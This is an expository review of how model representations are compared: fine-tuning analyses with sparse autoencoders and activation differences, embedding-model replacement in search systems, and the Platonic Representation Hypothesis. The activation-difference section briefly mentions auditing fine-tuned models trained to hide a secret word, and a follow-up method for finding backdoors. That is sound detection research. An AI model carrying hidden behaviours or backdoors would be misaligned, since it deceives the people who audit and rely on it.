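Two ways of describing the same vectors can give very different impressions, even with identical input. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) compared a model's raw vectors before and after fine-tuning, then compared them again after passing both sets through a sparse autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder converts a vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Each number is the strength of one feature, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as program code or apologies. The strength zᵢ of feature i is

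aᵢ = (h − b) · wᵢ + cᵢ

zᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ is above the threshold τᵢ, and 0 otherwise

where h is the model's vector and the other quantities come from training the autoencoder.

Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google with 26 layers, separately on four tasks. The autoencoders were ones that Google had trained on the model before this fine-tuning, and the largest turns 1,152 coordinates into 262,144 features. These are the average cosines between the original and the fine-tuned model at the end of training:

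| Task | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, features | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

(The paper's introduction gives the lowest figure as 0.509 instead of 0.557, without stating the size of the autoencoder.) Chopra concludes that the stable raw vectors hide a substantial change in meaning.

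Part of the contrast comes from the cosine scale. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 are 16 degrees apart, and the difference between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.96) = 0.28 times as long as either one, which is a noticeable change. If the vectors also share a large common part, the part that distinguishes one token from another could have changed much more. Chopra gives neither centred cosines nor the cosine between unrelated tokens, so it isn't clear how stable the raw vectors are.

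The autoencoder could also exaggerate small changes. Suppose it has two features at right angles, each with a threshold of 1. A token's values for them are 1.02 and 0.98 before fine-tuning, and 0.98 and 1.02 afterwards. The raw cosine is 0.999. But only the first value is above the threshold before fine-tuning, and only the second is afterwards, so the feature lists are (1.02, 0) and (0, 1.02), with a cosine of 0. With 262,144 features, many may be near their thresholds for any given token. Subtracting b can also lower the cosine, because it may remove part of what all vectors share.

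A control experiment could measure the autoencoder's sensitivity. For each token, one would take the original model's vector, add a random vector of the same length as the change caused by fine-tuning, and pass the result through the autoencoder. If the feature cosine again fell to about 0.56, the autoencoder's sensitivity would explain the drop. If it stayed much higher, fine-tuning would have moved the vectors in directions that affect the features more than random directions do. Chopra pushed the original vectors along the main directions of change and counted the features that switched on or off, but didn't repeat this with random directions.

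Some evidence suggests that changes in the features reflect more than the size of the change in the raw vectors. At layer 22, the raw vectors changed slightly more for tool calling than for refusals, but the features changed much less. However, the tool-calling figures come from only 13 test texts, which were also of a different kind from the refusal texts.

Another useful check is whether an autoencoder trained on the original model can still reconstruct the fine-tuned model's vectors. If it can't, its features no longer describe those vectors properly. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports from a similar check that autoencoders that describe vectors in words still work on lightly fine-tuned models. This is encouraging for the general approach, but it doesn't show how sensitive Gemma's sparse features are to fine-tuning.

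The autoencoder results therefore show that a high raw cosine can miss changes, but 0.557 doesn't measure how much meaning changed. The evidence is weaker still for Chopra's conclusion that refusal training, unlike the other tasks, mainly affects early layers. That conclusion is based on 30 features switching at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But Chopra took the ten most frequently switched features for each direction of change flagged as unusual, and there were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The count for every task is therefore ten times the number of flagged directions. Both cosines for refusal training are lower at layer 22, which suggests more change there than at layer 7.

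### Where the changes appear

In 2020, Merchant and colleagues reported that fine-tuning BERT mostly affected its top layers, nearest the output. Newer models show a similar pattern. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the published original and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these models because the fine-tuned versions had learned only from example answers, without the later training on human preferences that many chat models receive.

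In OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. Direct cosines also fell near the end. The average vector moved by more than 12 units in the last few layers and by less than 1 in most earlier layers, but this comparison is less informative because the vectors also grow near the output.

A large difference at a late layer doesn't have to originate there. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so if δ is the difference between the fine-tuned and the original vector, then

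δ after a layer = δ before it + the difference in what the layer adds

A small change in an early layer passes to later layers, which can amplify it. So even if fine-tuning had changed only the first layer's weights, the vectors could differ most at the last layer.

Accumulation is probably only part of the explanation. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models themselves and found that the attention weights changed more in later layers. In OLMo2-13B, the change rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last one. Layers whose weights changed more tended to have lower cosines (a correlation of −0.79).

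### Changed parts and important parts

The layers that change most during fine-tuning may not be the ones a model relies on for its new task. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared the two in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned each model separately on six datasets, two each for sentiment analysis, question answering and English-to-French translation.

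To find the important parts, they used edge attribution patching, which treats the model as a network of components joined by connections. It runs the model on a normal text, such as "a sometimes tedious film", and on a corrupted copy that hides *tedious*. The importance of the connection from component u to component v is then approximately

S(u → v) = |average of ∇L · Δa|

Here Δa is the change in v's input when u receives the corrupted text, and L is the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer. The gradient ∇L measures how strongly L depends on v's input. A connection gets a high score if hiding the crucial word changes what it carries and that change affects the answer.

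This is an approximation, so the researchers checked it by actually replacing the values carried by the 400 highest-scoring connections with those from the corrupted text. Performance fell by 79 to 86%, depending on the model and task. Doing the same to 400 random connections lowered it by 44 to 67%. The ranking finds connections that matter more than average, although the random ones mattered too.

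The vectors changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, while the important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often elsewhere. Li and colleagues describe the relation between change and importance as weak, but they don't give a correlation coefficient.

The importance score also measures how much the fine-tuned model depends on a component, not how much it depends on the change fine-tuning made to that component. A component that recognises *tedious* as a negative word may be essential for judging reviews even if it already worked well before fine-tuning. The last layers may change a great deal just to put the answer in the required format. Testing the effect of a change requires undoing it and checking whether the new behaviour disappears.

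Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the original and fine-tuned versions of a language model. In one comparison with OLMo2-13B, swapping the first or last fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.3. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

In their other experiment, which gave clearer results, they trained small add-on matrices in only some of the layers and compared this with training them in every layer. On school mathematics, OLMo2-7B reached 37.5% accuracy when they trained only the second of five equal blocks of layers, against 28% when they trained all five. Training only the last block of OLMo2-1B gave 13.5%, against 19% for all five. They also divided OLMo2-13B into ten blocks and tested it on recognising toxic language. Accuracy was highest when they trained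 only the fifth block (47.7%) and lowest when they trained only the tenth (38.2%). The layers that change most in ordinary fine-tuning thus seem to be poor places to concentrate the training, though their changes may still be useful when the other layers change as well.

Li and colleagues have evidence that changing important components can harm performance. They identified the components that two tasks shared, froze them, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on one of the tasks. In all nine tests, the model performed better on the other task than it did after ordinary fine-tuning, by 2 to 84%. Freezing an equal number of unimportant components would have been a useful control, since any freezing limits how much a model can change.

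### What an average difference vector shows

All the scores so far measure how much a vector changed. Subtracting the old vector from the new one also gives the direction of the change, and averaging that difference over many texts can reveal what the model was trained on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

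δ̄ⱼ = average of (fine-tuned vector at j − original vector at j)

at the model's middle layer. They interpreted the result in two main ways. One was to insert the difference vector into a model's processing of a short prompt and see which tokens the model then predicted. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these included *Culinary*. The other was to add a multiple of the difference vector to the fine-tuned model's internal vectors while it wrote. A model trained on risky financial advice, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, instead recommended tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

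A numerical example shows why a similarity score would miss this. Suppose that fine-tuning moves every text's vector, which has length 1, by 0.02 in a common direction and by 0.2 in a random direction specific to that text. Both directions are at right angles to the original vector and to each other. The cosine between a text's vectors before and after fine-tuning is then 0.9804, compared with 0.9806 without the common shift. Averaging the differences between these vectors over 10,000 texts shrinks the random part to about 0.2/√10,000 = 0.002 but leaves the common shift at 0.02. CKA and PNKA subtract the average vector, so they can't detect the common shift.

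The average difference can also fail to show a change. It is zero if half the texts move in one direction and the other half move equally far in the opposite direction, even though every text's cosine has fallen.

To test how much information the difference vectors contain, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts or bad advice, some had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. The agent could also send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified at least the broad topic for 91% of the fine-tuned models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no difference vectors. Another language model graded the answers, and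 the gap remained when the researchers used other graders.

They also undid part of the change to see whether it mattered. In the fine-tuned model, they replaced the part of each vector that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the original model:

h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, so the shift had been helping with those texts. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text. The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training text is about baking, the model can lower its errors by always leaning towards baking. The result on ordinary text was unclear for the third model, Gemma 3 1B. Its vectors had changed so much that inserting the original values along other directions also disrupted it, which shows that two models with a common origin can drift too far apart for simple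 substitution to work.

The finding applies mainly to narrow fine-tuning. Turning a base model into a general chat model left little or no readable trace. Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the traces. With equal amounts of web text and fine-tuning text, the agent's average grade no longer rose above the level for identifying the broad topic. Mixing also made the intended false facts harder to learn, most clearly for Llama 3.2 1B. A model without a readable average difference may therefore still have changed in ways that matter.

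Follow-up work from 2026 mostly extends the method. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* applies it at every layer to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. It also estimates how a shift at one layer would alter the final layer, because a direction in the middle of a model may not yet correspond to any output word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* turns the differences into written descriptions instead of lists of tokens.

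Any method that interprets differences between models can raise false alarms. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a method related to the sparse autoencoder that learns features from two models at once and looks for those that changed. In a test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, no feature stood out the way some did after real fine-tuning. This is a minimum requirement, since identical models have no differences to misread. A harder test would compare two models fine-tuned on the same broad mixture of text with different seeds.

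### An average score that hides a small group

An average of per-text scores, like a global score, can hide large changes in a few texts' embeddings. For example, a company might fine-tune a model in two ways and, for each of 1,000 test texts, calculate the cosine between the embeddings before and after fine-tuning. The two averages could be similar even if the first version changes every embedding slightly, while the second barely changes most of them but greatly changes those of 30 questions about one medicine.

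| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1,000 texts at 0.97 | 970 texts at 0.99, 30 texts at 0.32 |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Median | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 5th percentile | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 1st percentile | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Texts below 0.8 | 0 | 30 |

The averages are the same, and the median makes the second version look safer. The 5th percentile doesn't show the problem either, because the medicine questions make up only 3% of the texts. Sorting the texts by score and reading the lowest ones would reveal it.

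The average difference vector wouldn't help much here. For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.32 means that each medicine question moved by √(2 − 2 × 0.32) = 1.17. These 30 movements contribute at most 0.035 to the average over all 1,000 texts, and less if the questions moved in different directions. The average difference is better at finding a small shift that all texts share.

Chopra also averages the cosines over all the tokens in a text before averaging over texts, which can hide changes within a text. A large change in the representation of the medicine's name, for example, would count for little in a long question. Chopra used 100 test texts for most tasks, and a random sample of that size has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no examples of a kind of text that makes up 1% of the material.

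As with individual words, repeated runs with different seeds would show which texts score low by chance.

### Do the scores predict changed behaviour?

The noisy-data study comes closest to answering this for individual texts. It divided the test texts by whether clean and noisy training led to the same prediction. In most cases, the texts with different predictions had lower centred cosines in the deeper layers and lower CKA. The largest gap in CKA was for Qwen2 trained with 40% of the sentiment labels reversed. In the final layer, CKA was 0.260 among texts with changed predictions and 0.612 among the rest. For Llama-2 on question answering, the order was slightly reversed.

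Some link is to be expected at the final layer, as with image classifiers. But CKA within a group can be 1 even after an obvious change. If the positive and negative reviews in the group had swapped places exactly, their similarities to one another could stay the same. The low CKA of 0.260 must therefore reflect more than such a swap. PNKA, calculated against all the test texts, could detect the swap, because the reviews would also have moved relative to the texts that stayed in place.

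The behaviour of the models trained on noisy labels also depended heavily on the seed. With 40% of the labels reversed, Llama-2's accuracy on sentiment was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2% in three runs that differed only in the seed. A link between vectors and predictions in one run may not hold in another. Vectors also changed for texts whose predictions stayed the same, so a changed vector doesn't imply a changed prediction.

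Other studies relate whole-space scores to performance. In *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports*, Luisto, Petäinen and colleagues (2026) trained a Finnish language model further on unlabelled text from various sources and measured how much this helped a simple classifier on nine labelled datasets. Larger changes in the text vectors at the first three layers tended to go with larger gains, while changes at later layers had no strong relation to them. The researchers present this only as a hypothesis, because they picked it out from 11,739 correlations without correcting for the number of comparisons. The size of the change was also a poor guide to how much the model had learned. The model's prediction errors on legal texts fell sharply during training, yet the vectors for those texts changed least.

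*When Adaptation Hurts* (Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues, 2026) examines fine-tuned versions of MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images. It found that they did better on very different kinds of image when the decoder's vectors had stayed close to the original's (correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8), but closeness in the encoder had almost no relation to performance.

None of these results shows how well an individual text's score predicts whether the model will answer that text differently. As with image classifiers, a direct test would have to compare low-scoring and high-scoring texts on which the original model was equally confident.

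## Text embedding models exchanged in a search system

A search system built on text embeddings uses a model to encode each document once and stores the resulting vector. The same model encodes each query, and the system returns the query's nearest neighbours, which are the documents with the highest cosine similarity to it, often the top ten. If the operator replaces the model, the neighbour overlap for a query is the share of its original results that the system still returns. With ten results, an overlap of 0.4 means that a user who repeats a search after the change sees four of the same documents.

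### Equal scores, different results

Suppose a collection has 20 documents that answer a query, and two models each return ten results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Results on both lists (relevant) | 4 (4) | 4 (4) |
| Results on one list only (relevant) | 6 (4) | 6 (4) |
| Relevant results in the top ten | 8 | 8 |

Both models have a precision of 0.8, the share of results that are relevant, and both find 40% of the relevant documents. Neither is worse, because the collection has more good answers than fit on one list. In general, if two lists of equal length have precisions P₁ and P₂, then

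|P₁ − P₂| ≤ 1 − overlap

since only the unshared results can make a difference. A high overlap therefore guarantees similar precision, but similar precision guarantees nothing about overlap.

Equal benchmark scores don't prove equal quality either. MS MARCO, a widely used set of web queries and passages, has about one passage judged relevant per query. If that passage is among the four results the models share, both models have perfect recall (the fraction of judged relevant documents found), even if model B's other six results are useless.

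Two models with similar average scores can also succeed on different queries. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) tests whether the first result for a programming query is code that works. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 succeeded on 33.1% of 939 queries and its predecessor, Gemini Embedding 001, on 32.9%. The significance test uses only the queries on which exactly one model succeeded, and its p-value of 0.958 implies about 360 such queries. Upgrading would therefore change the outcome of more than a third of the queries, even though the average score would stay almost the same.

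### The 2024 comparison of 19 models

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2024) compared 19 embedding models then in common use, including models from OpenAI and Cohere and the open E5, BGE and GTE families. They used five collections from the search benchmark BEIR, each with 3,600 to 171,000 documents, which they split into 256-token chunks. For each pair of models, they calculated CKA over all the chunks and the Jaccard similarity of the search results, averaged over 25 queries per collection.

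CKA was high for most pairs of models, and usually highest within a family. Three models from different developers, bge-large, UAE-Large and mxbai-embed-large, were almost identical by this measure. The models' top ten results agreed much less. Most pairs had a Jaccard similarity below 0.5, so they shared fewer than seven of the ten results, and only the most similar models exceeded 0.6.

Agreement was lower still on the two larger collections. The open model closest to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large was SFR-Embedding-Mistral. Their Jaccard similarity was about 0.6 on a collection of 5,000 scientific abstracts but 0.18, or about three shared results in ten, on TREC-COVID, the largest collection. The collections also differ in subject, so this comparison alone can't show that size caused the drop. Treny Ortega's scientific papers are better evidence, because the overlap there fell when the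 same models searched a larger pool.

On the smallest collection, Caspari and colleagues varied k, the number of results retrieved, from one to the whole collection. Similarity peaked at very small k, dropped, and then unavoidably rose to 1, because the overlap expected by chance grows with k. The model families that CKA had identified were clear only at large k. At the small k that matters to users, a model from another family was sometimes the closest match.

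### Measurements from 2026

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, measured how far down the old model's list one has to look to find the new model's results. Their measure is

ρ(50) = 1 − average of |new top 10 ∩ old top 50| / 10

or the share of the new top ten that the old model ranked below 50th place. These are some of their results for one million MS MARCO passages:

| Old model | New model | Recall, old | Recall, new | ρ(50) |
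|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-base | e5-base | 0.8805 | 0.8796 | 11.3% |
| bge-small | bge-base | 0.8652 | 0.8805 | 14.0% |
| bge-base | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.8805 | 0.9069 | 18.3% |
| bge-m3 | bge-small | 0.8586 | 0.8652 | 24.5% |
| MiniLM-L6 | bge-m3 | 0.8335 | 0.8586 | 29.2% |

The models in the top row, e5-base and bge-base, have nearly the same recall, but on average about one of e5-base's top ten results is missing from bge-base's top 50. They come from different families, yet they agree more than bge-m3 and bge-small, which share a family name. Most of the new results were already near the top of the old list, so a low top-ten overlap often means that documents have moved down the ranking rather than disappeared from it.

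The missing documents hardly affected the benchmark scores. When Zhao and colleagues let the new model choose only from the old model's top 50, recall rose for seven of ten model pairs and fell by at most 0.0037 for the others. They suspect the rise comes from sparse relevance judgments. A new model that searches the whole collection finds passages that nobody has judged, and the benchmark counts them as misses. On 97 queries with much more thorough judgments, the apparent advantage of restricting the new model almost disappeared, although most of those checks used the old model's top 500 rather than its top 50.

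Models also differ in which queries they perform worst on. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) compares the worst-performing 10% of queries for each model. For pairs of general embedding models, these sets had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.5, against 0.05 by chance, so roughly a third of one model's worst queries were not among the other's. Replacing one model with another can therefore fix some failing searches and break others.

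*SciRet* (2026) compares an embedding model with BM25, a standard keyword search method, and reports a Jaccard similarity of 0.213 between their top ten results. That is about 3.5 shared results, slightly more than the OpenAI and Mistral models shared on TREC-COVID, though the *SciRet* collection was much smaller.

### Similar representations, different rankings

Training data attribution tries to identify which documents in a language model's training data most influenced a given output. It resembles search, with the output as the query and the training documents as the collection. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026), Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 ways of ranking the documents. Four use gradients, which describe how training on a document would change the model's weights. Three use the model's internal states, two use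 separate text embedding models, and three use shared words.

They fine-tuned seven language models on each of five datasets and tested the methods on 1,000 random documents for every combination. For each pair of methods they measured:

- CKA between the document representations, along with a version restricted to the 25 nearest neighbours.
- The rank correlation between the two methods' scores for all the documents, averaged over test cases.
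- "Cross-method predictability", which is how often one method's scores could predict which of two random documents the other method would rank higher.

Methods that used the same kind of information generally had similar representations but often ranked documents differently. The gradient methods had high CKA with one another, but their rankings were much more weakly correlated, negligibly so for some pairs. BM25 and a method based on attention patterns also had fairly high CKA but different rankings. The two text embedding models were the exception and agreed on all three measures.

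To check whether CKA predicts agreement in rankings, the researchers grouped the methods into a tree according to each measure and compared the trees. The CKA tree had a correlation of only 0.05 with the tree based on rankings. Restricting the comparison to 25 neighbours raised this to 0.09. The CKA trees were much the same across language models and datasets (0.80), so instability doesn't explain the mismatch.

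Schoenegger and Roth's explanation for the gradient methods is less convincing. Since predictability was high where rank correlation was low, they conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking. But a ranking consists of such pairwise comparisons. Kendall's τ, one of their own rank correlations, is the share of pairs that two methods order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. Their predictor is a logistic regression with a single weight, fitted separately for each test case, and the weight can be negative. Its accuracy is therefore at most about

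(1 + |τ|) / 2

Two methods that rank the documents in exactly opposite orders would have a predictability of 1. If accuracy is high while the average τ is near zero, the methods must agree in some test cases and rank the documents in opposite orders in others. A method that sometimes reverses the order would be a poor substitute. The study didn't test whether predictability carries over to practical tasks.

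The researchers also read the five nearest neighbours of selected documents. BM25 often grouped documents that shared a prompt template, while the gradient and embedding methods more often grouped tasks with a similar structure. The same two methods could share none of the five neighbours for one document and most of them for another.

### Upgrading without re-encoding everything

A new model's query vectors can't be compared directly with the old model's document vectors, so an upgrade normally requires re-encoding the whole collection. An adapter is meant to postpone this by translating each new query vector into the old space. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) trained three kinds of adapter, including Procrustes alignment and a small neural network, on 20,000 documents encoded by both models. In tests with a million texts, the adapters recovered 95 to 99% of the results the new model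 would have returned. When the old vectors were averages of GloVe word vectors, the best adapter recovered 71.5%.

The high figures are surprising. An adapter learns to imitate the old model's vectors, so a perfect imitation would return the old model's results. It could match 95% of the new model's results only if the two models agreed on nearly all of them, far more than Caspari and colleagues found. The baseline is also odd. Without an adapter, new queries supposedly recovered 59 to 72% of the results, although the old model, MiniLM, produces vectors of 384 numbers and the new one, MPNet, produces vectors of 768.

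Zhao and colleagues tested five kinds of adapter on 15 pairs of models, scoring them against relevance judgments instead of the new model's own result lists. They point out that an adapter is only useful if it beats the old model, since keeping the old model takes no extra work. In an upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, an adapter needs 94.7% of the new model's recall to do so, and the best one reached 64%. Adapters beat the old model for only one of the 15 pairs, which consisted of two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, and by at most 0.0044.

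Retrieving 50 candidates with the old index, then encoding and re-ranking them with the new model, worked much better. For the upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, recall was within 0.0023 of the new model's after the system had encoded 26% of the million passages. With all 8.8 million passages, the shortfall grew to 0.009, as expected when 50 candidates are a smaller share of the collection. The operator still has to encode every document before retiring the old index.

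The old index can also help after the documents are re-encoded. Many search systems link each document to some of its neighbours and follow these links towards the query. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair*, kept the links built with an old model but replaced its vectors with those of GTE-large. The search still found 99.4% of the true top ten when the old model was BGE-large, but only 75.5% when it was MiniLM. A newly built index found 99.8%.

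*ResGraph* (2026) suggests that old links remain useful because a document's new neighbours tend to come from the same part of the old space as the document. Nearly all of them were within four links of it in the old graph. This alone is weak evidence, because with 32 links per document, four links could lead to a million others. But the sets reached in two to four steps also contained more of the new neighbours than random sets of the same size.

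### Translation without matching texts

Adapters need some documents that both models have encoded, but *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, vec2vec, that needs only a set of vectors from each model, computed from different texts. Vec2vec trains networks to convert both models' vectors into a shared space and back out. One part of the training objective makes the translated vectors hard to distinguish from real ones, another requires a vector to return to its starting point after a round trip, and a third preserves the similarities between pairs of texts. Without the third part, one translator's success rate fell from 91% to zero.

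A translation succeeds if the translated vector is closer to the target model's vector for the same text than to its vector for any other text. On 8,192 passages of the kind used in training, 82 to 100% of translations succeeded, depending on the models. On medical records, 1 to 100% did. The average cosine with the correct vector was a poor indicator of these failures. For one pair of models, it was 0.82 on medical records, although only 1% of translations succeeded. Some pairs needed no translation. Vectors from GTE and E5, both built on BERT, could be matched directly for nearly every passage, perhaps because the models started from similar weights.

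Jha and colleagues don't report neighbour overlap, and a translated vector can retrieve the right text without keeping the same neighbours. Suppose the translated vector has a cosine of 0.87 with the correct vector, and the error points in a random direction in 768 dimensions. A text whose cosine with the correct vector was 0.80 will have a cosine of about 0.70 with the translated one, so the right text still ranks first by a wide margin. But if the tenth and eleventh neighbours had cosines of 0.80 and 0.79 with the correct vector, the error has roughly a 28% chance of swapping them. Real errors aren't random, and an error that shifted all texts alike could leave the neighbour lists unchanged.

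It also matters whether the goal is to keep the old model's neighbours or to match the new model's. Rotating all the old document vectors into the new model's space preserves the old model's neighbour lists exactly. A more flexible translation can change the lists, but it can't recover distinctions that are missing from the old vectors.

*Lost in Embeddings* (2025) directly measures the overlap for a different kind of translation, in which a component converts image vectors into a form a language model can use. When each image was represented by the average of its vectors, it kept on average 55% of its ten nearest neighbours after conversion, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Another way of comparing the images gave an average of 38%.

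## Vision and language models compared with each other

A vision model trained only on images and a language model trained only on text share no training data and can't process the same input. If their embedding spaces resemble each other, the most likely reason is that images and texts describe the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this resemblance exists and is growing, and propose that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and better models are supposed to recover more of the reality behind them.

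### Why images and text might lead to the same space

Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because fewer representations work for a model that must do many tasks. They add that larger models can get closer to the best representation, and that training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also work through an idealised case. The world is a series of events, and each event has exactly one image and one description. A model learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. Under mild conditions, the best such model gives two observations a and b the dot product

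f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If dogs and leads occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the first term is log 4, or 1.39, for images. It is the same for text, because the descriptions occur together exactly as often as the images do. An image model and a text model would therefore end up with the same table of similarities.

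Real images and captions don't correspond one to one. A caption can't convey everything about a solar eclipse, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the information an image and its caption share limits how closely their embeddings can agree. In a first test, the embeddings of more detailed captions agreed better with those of the images.

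### Mutual kNN on images and captions

To compare the two kinds of model, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. The vision model embeds the image, the language model embeds the caption, and each image–caption pair counts as one object. They calculated each object's neighbour overlap from its ten nearest images and its ten nearest captions. Mutual kNN is the average over all n objects:

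mutual kNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

A vision model might place a photograph of a lighthouse near images of other lighthouses and a factory chimney, while a language model places its caption near captions about lighthouses and harbours. Only the lighthouses count as shared neighbours. "Mutual" here means that a neighbour appears in both models' lists, not that two objects appear in each other's lists.

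Each model has many layers, and nobody knows in advance which ones correspond, so the researchers compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better matched the vision models more closely, and the relationship was roughly linear. The highest score for any pair of models was 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten.

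The score expected by chance is easy to work out. If the two lists are unrelated, each of the k objects on one list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the other, so

chance baseline = k / (n − 1) = 10 / 1,023 = 0.0098

A score of 0.16 is about 16 times that, but still far from 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

The score between two models of the same kind is a more realistic ceiling than 1. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models on the same Wikipedia pairs. The best score between the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B was 0.143, while pairs of vision models reached 0.538 and two language models about 0.5. Image–text agreement was mainly in later layers, though the last layers never matched best.

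With more informative captions, image–text scores rose above 0.3, higher than the score between CLIP's image and text encoders. CLIP's training brings each image close to its own caption but doesn't require the two to have the same neighbours.

Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with one another. The models that solved more of the 19 test tasks had neighbour lists more similar to each other's. But many of the 78 had learned from artificial images, so the weaker models may have differed because of their unusual training data.

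### Wide models and long searches

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that large models can score higher on similarity measures just because they are large. One cause is width, the number of coordinates in a vector. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors with d independent coordinates each, CKA is about

d / (n + d)

With 1,024 objects, two unrelated sets of random vectors get a CKA score of about 0.11 with 128 coordinates, 0.50 with 1,024 and 0.80 with 4,096. In a wide space, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so each object's similarity to itself is much larger than its similarity to anything else. Both similarity tables then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike. Real coordinates are correlated, which weakens the effect, but Gröger and colleagues confirmed on real vision models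 that the correction to CKA grows with width.

The other cause is depth, the number of layers. Two 10-layer models have 100 layer pairs between them, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 100 would typically be 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,024 would be 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but deeper models still have more layer pairs that could score high.

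Mutual kNN is much less vulnerable to both problems. Its chance baseline depends on k and n but not on the width of the vectors, and searching many layers raises the score only slightly. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, the standard deviation of the chance score is about 0.001 if the objects vary independently, so searching 1,024 layer pairs would add only about 0.003.

### Calibration by shuffling the pairs

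To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one. Each model's own space stays exactly as it was, but any real correspondence between the two spaces disappears. They recompute the score for every pair of layers, using the same shuffle throughout, and record the highest. Repeating this several hundred times shows how high the best score can get by chance. The threshold τ is roughly the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and the calibrated score is

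calibrated = (raw − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the raw score is below τ

Shuffling before choosing the best layer pair is important because, in a test on random data, calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still favoured deeper models.

These invented scores show how calibration can remove an apparent trend:

| Comparison | Raw score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
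| CKA, small language model | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| CKA, large language model | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Mutual kNN, large language model | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.15 |

The raw CKA doubles from the small model to the large one, but its threshold more than doubles. Mutual kNN hardly changes because its threshold is so low.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the 2024 comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability, defined as its rank at predicting text:

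| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance (DINOv2 vision models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis holds that models are converging on "shared local neighborhood relationships" rather than on a shared overall geometry. It is named after Aristotle, Plato's student.

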